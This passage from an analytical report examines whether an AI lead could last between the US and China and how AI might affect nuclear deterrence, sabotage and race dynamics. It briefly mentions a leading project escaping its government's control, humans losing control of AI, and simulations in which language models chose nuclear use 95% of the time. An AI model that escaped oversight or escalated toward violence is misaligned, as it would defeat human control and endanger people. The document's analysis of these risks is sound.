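Here x is the size of the economy, x₀ is its starting size and t is the time in years. An economy of size 2 starts out growing at 10% a year, and an economy of size 1 at 5%.

| Year | Larger economy | Smaller economy | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 5 | 4 | 1.33 | 3 |
| 9 | 20 | 1.82 | 11 |

Under the equation, the larger economy becomes infinite in year 10, so the equation must stop being true before then, because land, energy or something else would run out. But it shows why an early lead could widen even if both countries had the same technology and policies.

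The smaller economy follows the same path as the larger one, ten years later. It reaches size 2 in year 10 and size 20 in year 19. The delay stays at ten years, but ten years brings more and more growth. Likewise, being seven months behind in AI is a minor handicap if AI improves slowly, and a serious one if seven months brings as much progress as decades used to.

Davidson acknowledges that most economists don't expect AGI to speed up growth very much.

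### Why the leader would need half of the world's output

Countries that trade with each other grow partly as a unit, so it is harder for one of them to outgrow the others. The United States produces about 25% of world output. If the rest of the world had the same technology and traded freely, it would be the larger unit and would grow faster. Davidson therefore concludes that a country or trading bloc needs more than half of world output to outgrow the rest. The United States and its allies together already produce that much, but the United States alone would have to double its share.

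Davidson thinks an economic lead in AI could last. Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the industrial revolution, by Davidson's figures, and a similar rise would take the American share from 25% to about 70%. The eightfold increase has to apply to the ratio of American output to everyone else's, because eight times 25% is 200%. That ratio would rise from 1:3 to 8:3, giving the United States a 73% share.

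The eightfold rise also looks too large. On the economic historian Angus Maddison's widely used estimates, Britain's share rose from about 3% in 1700 to 9% in 1870, and the rise is eightfold only if measured from around 1500. A threefold rise would take the United States to almost exactly half, so the comparison with Britain does not show that the United States would pass Davidson's threshold.

The White House has drawn the same parallel. Historians call the way industrialising countries pulled away from the rest of the world the Great Divergence. The Council of Economic Advisers' *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence* (2026) asks whether AI will cause a second one. The White House's annual economic report repeated the argument in April, in *The Revolution of Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

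The Council lists estimates of how much AI could add to output over ten years, including 0.9–1.6% for the United States from the economist Daron Acemoglu, 7% for the world from Goldman Sachs, and 20–45% for the United States from researchers at the Bank for International Settlements. We can compare these with Davidson's threshold by assuming that all the gains went to the United States. Goldman's estimate would then raise the American share of world output from 25% to about 30%, and the 45% estimate would raise it to about 33%.

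The Council leaves AGI out of its analysis but cites a model by the economist Robin Hanson in which machines can do all human work and growth reaches 45% a year. If the United States grew that fast while everyone else grew at 3% a year, it would pass half of world output in a little over three years. The argument that one country could outgrow the world therefore requires machines that can replace almost all human labour, and a period in which only one country or bloc has them.

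Even then, the leader would depend on others for a while. Davidson considers a case in which a sudden end to trade cuts every country's output to a third. A country with more than half of world output might accept that loss for a short time, use the threat of ending trade to get better terms, or withdraw from trade gradually. This may underrate the difficulty, because an American economy without Dutch lithography machines or Chinese magnets would have trouble building the chips and robots that were supposed to make it grow.

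### What copying does to the lead

Davidson's greatest doubt is about diffusion. Copying a technology is usually easier than inventing it, which is partly why Japan and China grew faster than the United States for decades. If the smaller economy in the earlier example could use some of the leader's technology, part of the gap between the two growth rates would close.

| Effect of copying | Ratio in year 0 | Ratio in year 5 | Ratio in year 9 |
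|---|---|---|---|
| No copying | 2 | 3 | 11 |
| Closes half the gap in growth rates | 2 | 2.4 | 4.2 |
| Closes the whole gap | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Follower grows a fifth faster than the leader | 2 | 1.7 | 1.3 |

If the follower closes only half the gap by copying, the leader still pulls ahead, but more slowly. The lead shrinks only if the follower grows faster than the leader, which becomes harder as the leader's growth accelerates.

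Davidson nevertheless expects a lot of copying by default. AI could supply expert thinking, but most of the world's factories, raw materials and manual workers are outside the United States. For example, American AI companies would compete to sell their services to German manufacturers, who would then build the new robots in Germany. To prevent this, the American government would have to block sales that made its own companies and citizens richer. Davidson thinks that it might do so as part of a bloc of allies trying to outgrow authoritarian states, and that the existing chip controls are a start. A small group that had seized power in the United States might also block them.

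Such a bloc might not hold together. If 51 of 100 equal members can outgrow the other 49, then 26 of the 51 can later do the same to the remaining 25. Davidson thinks a shared ideology could prevent this, and that the risk is lower for a single country because its government could stop a breakaway.

Critics think Davidson overrates copying. Engineers who take a new product apart need months or years to reproduce it, however quickly AI designed it. If research ran at 100 times the normal speed, the leader would make fifty years of ordinary progress during a six-month delay, and the copy would be obsolete before anyone finished it. Spies would also learn less if AI systems in a guarded data centre did the research and few people understood it.

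But the followers would also have AI, and AI that speeds up product design should speed up copying too. The critics' argument is strongest if the leader refuses to sell its best AI and its rivals' own AI is much worse, and weak if rivals are only slightly behind or can rent the leader's systems. Companies that supply scarce equipment might also refuse bad terms from the leader. ASML, for instance, could wait a few months and work with the runner-up.

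A temporary lead could become permanent if the leader used it to take something others could not get back. Davidson's example is energy in space, since less than a billionth of the sun's output reaches the Earth. It is unclear whether the leader could take more than its share, and capturing energy in space is a much more distant possibility than a lead in factories.

### How rivals get hold of AI capabilities

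Distillation, training a model on the outputs of a stronger one, is the cheapest way to catch up. A developer sends the stronger model a very large number of questions and tasks, records its answers, discards the bad ones and trains its own model to produce similar answers. The developer doesn't need to see the stronger model's weights or know how its owner trained it.

In September 2026 three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of distilling American models on a huge scale (The Next Web, *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*, 2026). *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (Reuters, 2026) quoted an American official as saying that the US government considered distillation the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with the Chinese companies told Reuters it was one factor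 among several.

An AI company can make distillation harder by hiding its model's reasoning and closing suspicious accounts. It can't prevent distillation entirely while it sells access to the public, because the answers that honest customers need can also be used to train a competing model. Other developers cannot distil a model that its owner keeps for internal use. Companies that mostly use their best models for their own research could therefore keep their lead for longer, though they would give up revenue.

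Theft could give a rival the model itself. Aschenbrenner warned in 2024 that China could steal the weights of an automated AI researcher and use them to start its own rapid improvement. Davidson points out that even an announcement can help rivals. When OpenAI introduced its o1 model, it published a graph showing that performance rose when the model used more computing power on each question. From this, competitors could see what to try.

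Many developers also publish their models' weights. By Epoch AI's measure, the best models with public weights have been about four months behind the best private ones on average since January 2026. In 2025, Epoch AI found that models small enough to run on a single consumer graphics chip were a year or less behind the frontier.

Epoch AI's *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026) estimates that the cost of reaching a given test score with AI falls about 13-fold a year. *The Price of Progress* (2025) gives a lower general estimate of five to ten times a year. In one unusually fast case, the cost of answering a question from a PhD-level science test at 75% accuracy fell 750-fold in less than eighteen months, from about 30 cents in January 2025 to 0.04 cents.

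On these estimates, a country that gets a capability seven months late pays about a fifth to two fifths of the original cost. That would be a good bargain for most businesses, but not for a government that needed the capability immediately, for instance to defend its computer networks.

### How far behind Chinese models are

Epoch AI found that every model at the frontier of its capabilities index since 2023 was American, and that Chinese models were seven months behind on average. The gap ranged from four to fourteen months.

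The gap seemed to be closing for most of 2026. In April, Caixin Global (2026) reported a gap of 2.7%, citing Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), which described the gap as almost completely closed. According to *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026), the investment research firm Bloomberg Intelligence measured a gap of 6% in June, down from an average of 10–15% over the previous twelve months. The gap had narrowed partly because a model from the Chinese company Zhipu had reached the top of a global ranking for coding agents. In October, China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put the gap at about 3%. China Daily is a state newspaper, but its figure was close to Stanford's.

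Then the gap appeared to widen sharply. Qi (祁, 2026), in *美国大模型为何再度领先？* ("Why are American large models ahead again?"), reports early December scores on an index by the testing firm Artificial Analysis. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65, while the best Chinese model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 47 and came twelfth.

China's apparent loss of a year of progress came from a change in the tests. At the end of October, Artificial Analysis added harder tests of software engineering, scientific research and reasoning, and kept more of the questions secret. The same Kimi model had ranked fourth before the change. Qi, who works in the Chinese AI industry, thinks the change was reasonable because long and difficult tasks are now the best measure of a model.

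In July, the month after Bloomberg's record low of 6%, American and British government testers measured how well models could carry out cyberattacks, and the results support that view. Shen (2026), in *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*, reported that Kimi K3 scored 32.2% overall, while the top American models averaged 76.2%. A test cannot show how far apart the best models are when they all score close to full marks, so the small gaps of early 2026 probably understated the American lead in difficult work.

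In late November, Ahmed (2026) wrote in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that the gap may be as long as nine months, and linked it to export controls and the crackdown on distillation. Nine months is within the range that Epoch AI has observed since 2023. The American lead may have started to grow again, but the figures don't yet show that it differs from the leads of earlier years. These comparisons also leave out unreleased models.

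### Brands and Leonard on American advantage

Whether the lead can last also matters to the dispute between Hal Brands and Mark Leonard. Brands bases stability on American advantage, while Leonard, in a chapter of Brands's 2026 collection, predicts that AI will become a commodity. Many sellers would then offer much the same AI, so none could charge much for it or gain much power by withholding it.

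*How the US Could Lose the AI Arms Race to China* (Brands, 2025) argued that the leader in an era's main technologies tends to set that era's rules, but called the American position "perilous" because President Trump was dropping policies that held China back. On this view, stability depends on each American government continuing to protect the lead. The policies that protect it also give China a lasting reason to want a different arrangement.

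The fall in prices supports Leonard's argument. Roytburg (2026), in *The latest ‘crack in the thesis’ for the trillion-dollar AI boom*, described cheaper AI as a problem for the investors funding the boom. If prices fell faster than sales grew, American companies could struggle to fund the next generation of models, and their lead would be harder to maintain.

But last year's AI may become a commodity while the newest AI stays scarce. According to Qi, some people in the industry concluded during China's rapid catch-up that basic models were becoming a commodity and that competition would move to their uses. The results from late 2026 made that conclusion look premature.

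Even if every country had equally good models, some would have more chips to run them on. A country with seven times as much compute could run about seven times as many copies of the same model. Leonard could therefore be right about models while the United States kept a large advantage in how much work its AI could do. Brands's book does not resolve this. According to Alnajar, Brands's introduction treats Leonard's chapter as a scenario about broken alliances and does not address the argument about commodities.

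Leonard thinks the deeper contest is over which idea of the human being people build into digital systems. Cheap AI would not end that contest, and might intensify it if many states could afford to offer their own systems to others.

### Which countries use AI most

The country that builds the best AI may not use it most. The Council on Foreign Relations' *AI's Economic Winners* reports Microsoft's estimate that 16.3% of people in the countries studied used generative AI in the second half of 2025, up from 15.1% in the first half. The United Arab Emirates and Singapore were among the leaders, and the United States came 24th. China's official internet survey counted 515 million generative AI users in June 2025, or 36.5% of the population. Microsoft and the survey use different methods, so comparing their figures doesn't show where China ranks.

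AI use in American companies is widespread but often shallow. The Council of Economic Advisers reports that about 40% of American workers used generative AI at work, but only about 10% of firms used AI to produce goods and services in September 2025, up from less than 4% in 2023. In Europe, a European Central Bank survey of more than five thousand firms in late 2025 found that 7% used AI significantly and 27% did not use it at all. Firms most often named a lack of skills as the main barrier.

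American companies dominate the world market for chatbots. American models received 93% of visits to chatbot websites in August 2025, according to a RAND study of 135 countries cited by the Council on Foreign Relations. After DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, the Chinese share rose by 10 percentage points to 13% in two months, then settled at around 6%. Chinese models gained most in Russia, the Middle East, Africa and South America. Visit counts exclude companies that download a Chinese model and run it themselves, so the study probably understates China's reach.

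Ding has forecast that the United States is better placed than China to benefit from AI, because it has a broader base of universities and companies that can train ordinary engineers to use the technology. The American rank of 24th is weak evidence against this forecast, since Singapore and the Emirates are too small to become great powers. The European firms' complaint about skills fits Ding's theory well.

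China leads on some measures. About 37% of the world's top AI researchers work for Chinese organisations and 32% for American ones, and China receives nearly 70% of AI patents. But these measures carry little weight in Ding's theory because they describe invention and elite talent.

China's policy is a more serious problem for the forecast. Japan's government concentrated on a few centres of excellence, whereas China's has set targets for using AI throughout the economy. China could do better than its record with earlier technologies suggests, but only if those targets change how firms work, rather than just leading officials to report that they have met them.

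Nobody can yet tell from productivity figures whether an economic lead in AI can last. Jerome Powell, then chair of the Federal Reserve, said in March 2026 that the effects of generative AI had hardly begun to appear in the American economy. Factories took forty years to gain much from electricity, so a slow start is not evidence against either country. The most useful new evidence would be a survey asking firms in both countries the same questions about which tasks they had reorganised around AI.

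The Council of Economic Advisers ranks the United States first on most measures of AI investment, performance and use, with China second and the European Union third. In 2024 private AI investment was $109 billion in the United States and $9 billion in China, though the Council cites an estimate of $56 billion in Chinese public spending for 2025. It calls the gap between the best American and Chinese models "relatively small". Middle-income countries accounted for half of all use of generative AI in 2024 and low-income countries for less than 1%. These data are much stronger evidence that rich and poor countries will diverge than that the United States will leave China behind.

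### Recursive self-improvement

Whether someone expects recursive self-improvement soon, and how much acceleration they expect from it, largely decides whether they think a lead can last.

*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens et al., 2025) sorts experts into three groups. Those who hold the dominance doctrine think that once AI can do most AI research, progress will speed up so much that even a small lead will become impossible to close. Those who hold the replacement doctrine think AI will take over a lot of human work without giving any state the power to prevail over all others. Those who hold the extinction doctrine expect the same rapid progress as the first group, but think humans will lose control of the AI, so no state would win.

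The Cipher Brief, by contrast, describes AI as developing continuously, with no single threshold that gives anyone a decisive or permanent advantage. *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), by the former American national security adviser Jake Sullivan and Tal Feldman, separates two questions that people often combine: whether AI is heading for superintelligence, and whether rivals can copy breakthroughs quickly. AI could become extremely powerful and still spread fast.

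Whether a lead lasts also depends on how strongly better AI speeds up research. Suppose a country's AI improves at a rate proportional to Aᵖ, where A is its present level.

- If p is greater than 1, the ratio between the leader and a follower grows.
- If p equals 1, the ratio stays the same.
- If p is less than 1, the ratio shrinks, even though AI is helping to improve AI.

Automating research should increase p. But discoveries tend to get harder as the easy ones run out, and experiments need compute, which takes time to build. Recursive self-improvement can therefore happen without creating a permanent lead.

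AI took on much more AI research in 2026. In *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), OpenAI estimated that in October its agents, working without help, completed 46% of the assigned research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Success rates ranged from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users.

These numbers don't show how much faster research became. Even if AI did 46% of the work instantly and people did the rest at their old speed, research would go only about 1.85 times as fast (1 ÷ 0.54). By the same calculation, it would go ten times as fast if AI did 90% of the work, so the last stages of automation would speed research up the most.

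In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026), the evaluation group METR found a possible sign of faster progress. Using OpenAI's figures, METR calculated that pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen, had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 to 2025. The figures come from one company and measure predictions of its own code. More computing power or a new training method could also have caused the change, so the calculation does not show that AI researchers did.

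The results of broader tests are less dramatic. Epoch AI found that the frontier of its capabilities index had risen by a steady 14 points a year since September 2024. In November 2026 it also tested six models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, on tasks from its own staff's work. None met the standard it expects of an employee, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*.

Qi suspects that recursive self-improvement is one reason American models have moved ahead again, and perhaps a more important one than distillation or chips. American companies have the best models for doing research and the most chips for experiments. Later scores would be better evidence of the cause than one set alone. If the cause is recursive self-improvement, the time gap between American and Chinese models should keep growing even on tests that stay the same. If it was mainly the new version of the index,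 the gap should return to around seven months.

### One leading project or many

The number of projects also affects which state gains. *How Artificial General Intelligence Could Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations*, written for RAND by Pavel, Ke and colleagues, describes eight possible futures. The summary in RAND's *How AI Could Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations* (2025) distinguishes centralised development, in which a few actors build AGI, from decentralised development, in which many do.

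In "The New '90s", AGI development is centralised and the United States gains power while others trail, roughly as they did after the Soviet collapse. In "Cold War 2", development is decentralised and America's rivals gain, especially China. In "The Corked Bottle", the world halts AGI development. The scenarios illustrate what could happen and are not forecasts.

Centralisation would help whichever state controlled the leading project, not necessarily the United States, and the project might also escape its government's control. Davidson considers a company with a temporary monopoly on the best AI and $1 trillion worth of factories and machines. If these doubled every month, the company would have $512 trillion worth after nine months, more than the roughly $400 trillion worth in the rest of the world. Davidson thinks a doubling time of about a year is more likely soon after AGI, and that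 a government would have strong reasons to intervene.

In late 2026, AI development is fairly centralised at the frontier and much less so just behind it. Three American companies hold most of the top places on the Artificial Analysis index. China has dozens of strong developers, and Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, argues that this makes China harder to beat than if it relied on one. If one Chinese company fails or loses access to chips, another may take its place. But these developers also have to share China's limited compute. A government that came to believe in recursive self-improvement would have a reason to concentrate its chips in one project, even if many competing companies had served it well until then.

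## Whether AI could undo nuclear deterrence, and the danger while nobody knows

However rich a country became through AI, it could not safely invade a rival that could destroy its cities. To dominate another nuclear power, it would also need a way to destroy that power's weapons before launch or intercept them in flight. Experts disagree about whether advanced AI could provide one, and governments may have to make decisions before anyone knows.

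### From automated launches to visible submarines

The worries of the late 2010s were narrower. In 2018 Michael Horowitz discussed whether governments might let machines decide when to launch nuclear weapons. A state might do this if it feared that a surprise attack would kill its leaders before they could order retaliation. The Soviet Union built a partly automated system, known as the "dead hand", to retaliate in that event. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, suggest that automation might appeal to weaker states that are losing ground. An automated system could overlook things that people grasp intuitively, and an enemy might manipulate it.

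AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026) argues that no political leader would let AI make a decision as important as launching nuclear weapons. American law calls for a human in the loop, and Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in 2024 that AI should never have the authority to launch. A study of more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals from China's armed forces found none about nuclear decisions, though published requests are weak evidence about secret programmes. The article's greater concern is hypersonic missiles that use AI to steer around sensors and defences. These missiles could cut the time leaders have to decide from 15–30 minutes to less than ten.

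From 2024 some writers made much larger claims. Leopold Aschenbrenner argued that superintelligence could find even the quietest submarines and road-mobile missile launchers, and could build far better missile defences. Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, made a similar case in 2025 with Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the AI data company Scale AI. Trinkunas and Lin (2026) add that a state might be able to use non-nuclear technology to stop a rival from retaliating, which could create incentives to strike first in a crisis.

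### Fearon's case that deterrence will survive

James Fearon, whose bargaining theory explains why a rising state cannot promise restraint, rejected these claims in a chapter of the 2025 collection by Kreps and colleagues. He argues that nuclear weapons changed world politics because a state can use them against an enemy's cities without first defeating its army. North Korea has 7% of America's population and a tiny economy, but its nuclear weapons make it quite secure against invasion. To neutralise such weapons, a state with AGI would need either a first strike that destroyed nearly all of them or a nearly perfect defence.

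In a first strike, the attacker would have to find and destroy submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden stores at about the same time. Suppose the defender has 200 targets and the attacker wants a 99% chance of destroying all of them. If the attacks succeed or fail independently, each attack can have at most about a 1 in 20,000 chance of failing.

The attacker also could not test the whole operation. To be 95% confident that the failure rate was below 1 in 20,000, it would need about 60,000 realistic trials without a failure. It could run simulations instead, but they would depend on assumptions about the enemy that only a war could check. AI might produce a better plan, but human leaders would still have to risk their cities on it without a full test.

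A defender could make its nuclear forces harder to destroy by building decoys, moving its launchers at random or keeping bombers in the air. If AI made submarines easy to find in the oceans, the United States, Russia and China could put missile submarines in Lake Superior, Lake Baikal and Lake Qinghai, where enemy ships couldn't reach them.

A cyberattack on the command system might disable many weapons at once, so the attacker would not need hundreds of separate successes. Fearon replies that the effect would probably be temporary, so the attacker would still have to destroy the weapons or overthrow the government. States could also isolate their command systems more strictly from outside networks and protect orders with printed tables of random codes. If each code is used only once, its security does not depend on a mathematical problem that an AI might solve.

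Missile defence has similar problems. Missiles can change course unpredictably, and cheap decoys can give a defence many more objects to track. A state that could no longer rely on missiles could use underwater drones or smuggle small bombs into enemy cities. Russia has already developed Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo, apparently in part because of American missile defences. Fearon says he has no answer if AI could control the minds of enemy commanders, but adds that the world might then have more serious problems than nuclear deterrence.

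Rendall and colleagues object that a threat can be hard to imagine without being improbable. People speculating about how a superintelligence would disarm a nuclear power might be like gorillas wondering how humans could defeat them. This is a fair warning against certainty, but if people may credit AI with any ability they like, no defence is ever good enough, and a government can't use the argument to decide what to do. Fearon's reasoning seems persuasive for large, well-protected arsenals.

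The argument that nuclear deterrence would survive AI is weaker for small arsenals and for the period just after a breakthrough, because new submarines and launchers take years to build. Fearon accepts that a partial improvement in first-strike ability could lead to an arms race and make crises more dangerous. China would have more reason to worry about one than the United States, because it has about 600 warheads and the United States has about 3,700.

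Nuclear deterrence also protects a great power's homeland better than it protects disputed territory. If China were first to get much better AI for finding targets, it might use that AI to disable American forces early in an attack on Taiwan. Fearon guesses that AI will usually favour the defender, because an attacker has to cross open ground or water where sensors can find it. Even so, AI could change which state controls a disputed territory without making either great power's homeland easier to conquer.

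### Why a false belief could cause an attack

Karl Mueller, a political scientist at RAND, argues in the same collection that what leaders believe about AGI matters more for deterrence than what it can do. A government that expects a rival's AI to disarm it might attack even if that expectation is wrong. Mueller calls this preventive attack, a term he uses for much more than war. A state could fire missiles at data centres or chip foundries, hack or corrupt a model, cut off electricity, or threaten or even assassinate researchers.

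AI is particularly likely to produce such beliefs, according to AI Frontiers. China can deter the United States with 16% as many warheads, but leaders talk about AI as if a state with 16% of its rival's AI capability would be helpless. Outsiders can count data centres but cannot tell how a model would perform in a war. AI companies also have a financial reason to exaggerate what their products will do.

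Some of these beliefs might reduce the danger. Chinese leaders may be content to let American companies reach AGI first, then copy it and put it to better use. If so, an attack would destroy the research they hope to steal. Rendall and colleagues also expect many policymakers to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction until they see concrete evidence, which makes a preventive war less likely for now.

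The commitment problem is severe here because a state with a decisive advantage could ignore its earlier promises. In Robert Powell's bargaining model, a destructive enough war is never worth starting, so nuclear weapons should keep the peace. But the model assumes that a later war would be as destructive as one today. If the leading state could later disarm its rival while suffering little damage itself, the rival would have almost nothing left to bargain with.

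Even then, starting a nuclear war would make sense only for a government that thought domination was very likely and about as bad as nuclear war. A smaller attack, such as sabotage, is more tempting. Suppose a government sees a 10% chance that its rival will dominate it, and considers domination half as bad as nuclear war. If sabotage were certain to prevent domination, it would seem worthwhile as long as the chance that it led to nuclear war was below 5% (0.10 × 0.5). If sabotage had only a 50% chance of working, the limit would be 2.5%. A government could therefore accept a small risk of nuclear war to prevent something it considered unlikely.

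### How people behaved in wargames

Nobody has data on real crises of this kind, so researchers have used wargames. Jacquelyn Schneider, who directs wargaming at Stanford's Hoover Institution, told the institution that a wargame needs human players, rules, consequences and an immersive scenario. For *Hacking Nuclear Stability* (Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer, 2023), 580 people played in 115 teams. Each team acted as the cabinet of a nuclear state in a territorial dispute with an equally strong rival, in one mild crisis and one more serious one.

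The researchers randomly assigned the teams to four groups. Some teams had a secret way to hack into the rival's nuclear command system, some knew their own system had a weakness, some were in both positions, and some were in neither. If fear of losing its weapons leads a side to strike first, the teams that knew of a weakness should have been the most eager to launch.

Fear gave those teams no immediate incentive to use nuclear weapons first. Overconfidence was more dangerous, because players who could hack the rival's system were inclined to campaign aggressively against its nuclear forces and put their own on alert. Players whose own system was weak tended to let lower-ranking commanders launch weapons or to rely on automated launches, which increased the risk of an accident. This is evidence that leaders might consider automation, though players have less to lose than real presidents.

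In this game, the state that thought it had an advantage was more dangerous than the state that feared its rival had one. But the players faced weakness in a single crisis, not permanent domination by a rival, so the results are better evidence about first strikes in a crisis than about preventive attacks on AI projects.

CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability*, a study of AI in crises between nuclear powers, also suggests that ignorance alone is not enough to start a war. In the study, gaps in intelligence about a rival's algorithms made escalation more likely only after the two states had begun fighting below the nuclear level.

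Anger may matter too. *The Influence of Psychological Factors in the Search for Strategic Stability* argues that a desire for vengeance and the rise of rulers with few checks on their power add to the risk from four biases, including overconfidence, that can distort nuclear decisions. An attack that killed a rival's scientists could provoke a response that a calculation of likely losses would not predict.

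Simulations with AI players give inconsistent results. In *AI Arms and Influence*, language models used nuclear weapons 95% of the time in simulated crises. *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (League and Dawson, 2026) put AI players in charge of two nuclear states in a border dispute. The players staged nuclear demonstrations but avoided war over several turns. The outcome may depend heavily on how researchers set up the game.

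### Deterrence by sabotage

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think the threat of preventive attacks could keep the peace. If a state tried to dominate the world through AI, its rivals would sabotage the project, so no state would have a good reason to try. They call the arrangement mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War. Sabotage could begin with hidden tampering, continue with cyberattacks on a data centre's power or cooling, and end with missile strikes. To keep the arrangement stable, they recommend that governments explain in advance how they would escalate, build data centres far from cities and use inspections to reduce false alarms.

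*Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, separates the prediction that sabotage will stop a bid for dominance from the recommendation that governments should rely on it. For the prediction to come true, China must expect an American superintelligence to disempower it, China must respond with sabotage, and the United States must then back down to avoid a world war. If each of these three steps had a 70% chance given the ones before it, the prediction would have a 34% chance of coming true.

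China would also have to detect the American project in time. Satellites can find a large data centre, but they can't show whether it is training a superintelligence or answering customers' questions. Under nuclear deterrence, a state can wait until it has suffered an unmistakable attack before it responds, whereas under MAIM it has to act before the harm occurs, using evidence that may be wrong.

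It is also hard to decide which step in AI development should trigger an attack. Companies improve their models every few months, and any single improvement may not look like a bid for world domination. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine China or the United States going to war with a nuclear power over apparently harmless research. They think either country might do so if a rival's AI were visibly improving itself very fast, since the United States was prepared to risk nuclear war over Cuba in 1962. A precise red line would make the threat clearer, but Mueller points out that a rival could then safely go right up to it.

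One side might also have much less to lose than the other. A government that expects to lose the race may be willing to have its own AI industry wrecked in return for wrecking the leader's more valuable one. Threatening to respond in kind would not deter that government, and threatening anything worse would increase the risk of a wider war.

Cyberattacks may be less likely than physical sabotage to cause a war, but they may also be too weak to stop an AI project. In The Record's interview *Wargames director Jackie Schneider*, Schneider said that wargame players respond completely differently to cyberattacks and physical attacks. Schneider and colleagues cite a growing body of research that finds little or no evidence that cyber operations make crises more violent. But the American AI industry is large and spread out, and a developer can restore a damaged model from a copy. Crippling the industry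 would probably take physical attacks, and the United States would soon know who was responsible for them.

For these reasons, hidden sabotage that delays AI projects seems much more likely than a stable peace based on the threat of destroying them. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr doubts that the threat is credible and proposes mutual restraint and greater resilience instead.

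### Root's games

*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) models the race as a series of games between the United States and China. In the simplest game, each country chooses once whether to cooperate or to sabotage the other. If both cooperate, they get the most economic growth. But sabotage is the better choice for each country whatever the other does, so both choose it and end up worse off than if both had cooperated, as in the prisoner's dilemma.

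Root then adds repeated rounds, the option of a pre-emptive strike, and "wonder weapons" that AGI might make possible. Each addition makes competition more intense. Expecting to meet again can often help players cooperate, but perhaps it helps less here because a country that wins decisively does not have to worry about the next round.

Finally, Root adds shared dangers that build up, such as misuse of AI, its spread to more actors, or AI that pursues the wrong goals. These could create the conditions for cooperation. A small example with invented payoffs shows how. The American payoff comes first in each cell.

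| No shared risk | China cooperates | China sabotages |
|---|---|---|
| **US cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **US sabotages** | 4, 0 | 2, 2 |

Now suppose that each country's sabotage also increases the risk of a catastrophe, which costs both of them 1.5.

| Shared risk | China cooperates | China sabotages |
|---|---|---|
| **US cooperates** | 3, 3 | −1.5, 2.5 |
| **US sabotages** | 2.5, −1.5 | −1, −1 |

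If China cooperates, the United States now does better by cooperating too (3 against 2.5). But if China sabotages, the United States still does better by sabotaging too (−1 against −1.5). Mutual cooperation and mutual sabotage are therefore both stable, and which one occurs depends on what each country expects the other to do. Cooperating is better regardless of what the other country does only when the shared loss is above 2. A moderate danger would give the two governments a reason to agree without making either confident that the other will cooperate.

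They would also have to agree on how large the danger was. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes an exercise that RAND ran six times, in which participants advised the American president. In the scenario, they first learned that China had decided to spend $200 billion to reach AGI within a year. Then an American company said it had passed a threshold it considered AGI, and asked for government help.

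Participants were given the same information but differed in what worried them most. Those more worried about falling behind China wanted to speed up American AI or hold back China's, while those more worried about safety were willing to give up some of the American advantage for an understanding with China. Neither group had a reliable way to check the claims about China's timetable or the company's breakthrough, so better intelligence might have changed some of their recommendations.

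### Whether a faster race would be safer

Sarah Kreps, a political scientist at Cornell, thinks the most dangerous time is the long period before AGI, when no government knows how close its rivals are. Each may assume the worst and respond in ways that frighten the others. Kreps compares this with the years from 1945 to 1962, when uncertainty contributed to crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba. Faster development would shorten the period, provided governments could track one another's progress through test results and computing power in use. Once AGI arrived, it might help leaders foresee how a rival would interpret a blockade or a troop movement.

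Miles Brundage, who used to advise OpenAI on its readiness for AGI, thinks the race is the danger because competition gives companies a reason to cut corners. According to Brundage, companies sometimes held back a finished model for many months around 2023, but by 2025 they usually reported days or weeks of outside testing. The safety policies of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each allowed the company to relax its safeguards if competitors did.

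Armed forces could face the same pressure. Brundage describes a "flash war", in which automated systems on both sides react to each other and do serious damage before anyone can intervene. Leaders might also have only weeks or months to respond to a change in the balance of power, whereas Cold War leaders had years to develop ideas such as mutual deterrence.

Part of the disagreement is about how long the transition will last. Kreps assumed that AGI was 15 to 30 years away. Brundage predicted that by the end of 2027 computers would do almost every economically valuable computer task better and more cheaply than people. Progress in 2026 looked closer to Brundage's forecast, although AI agents still failed at many research tasks.

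Both could be right about the risks they describe. If the chance of a great-power war were 3% a year for 20 years, the chance of war over the whole period would be about 46%. If a faster race cut the period to four years but raised the yearly chance to 10%, the overall chance would be 34%. At 15% a year, it would be 48%. In this example, the faster race lowers the overall risk as long as it makes each year less than about five times as dangerous.

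However, Kreps's argument seems to depend mostly on transparency. Satellite photographs eased American fears of a Soviet missile lead in 1961, and building missiles faster would not have. Rendall and colleagues expect a race to make governments and companies more secretive. Kreps recognises that a state that is open about its progress could lose out to a secretive one. Bargaining theory also suggests that a sudden change is harder to negotiate over than a gradual one. More openness at the present pace therefore looks safer than going faster and hoping that openness will follow.

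Rendall and colleagues add that the United States may be in a race that China has not joined. They see little public sign that China is trying to reach superintelligence first, and American sales of H200 chips to China suggest that Washington has not consistently acted as if it were racing either. But if American leaders keep insisting on victory, China may decide that it has to compete.

### If no state controls the winner

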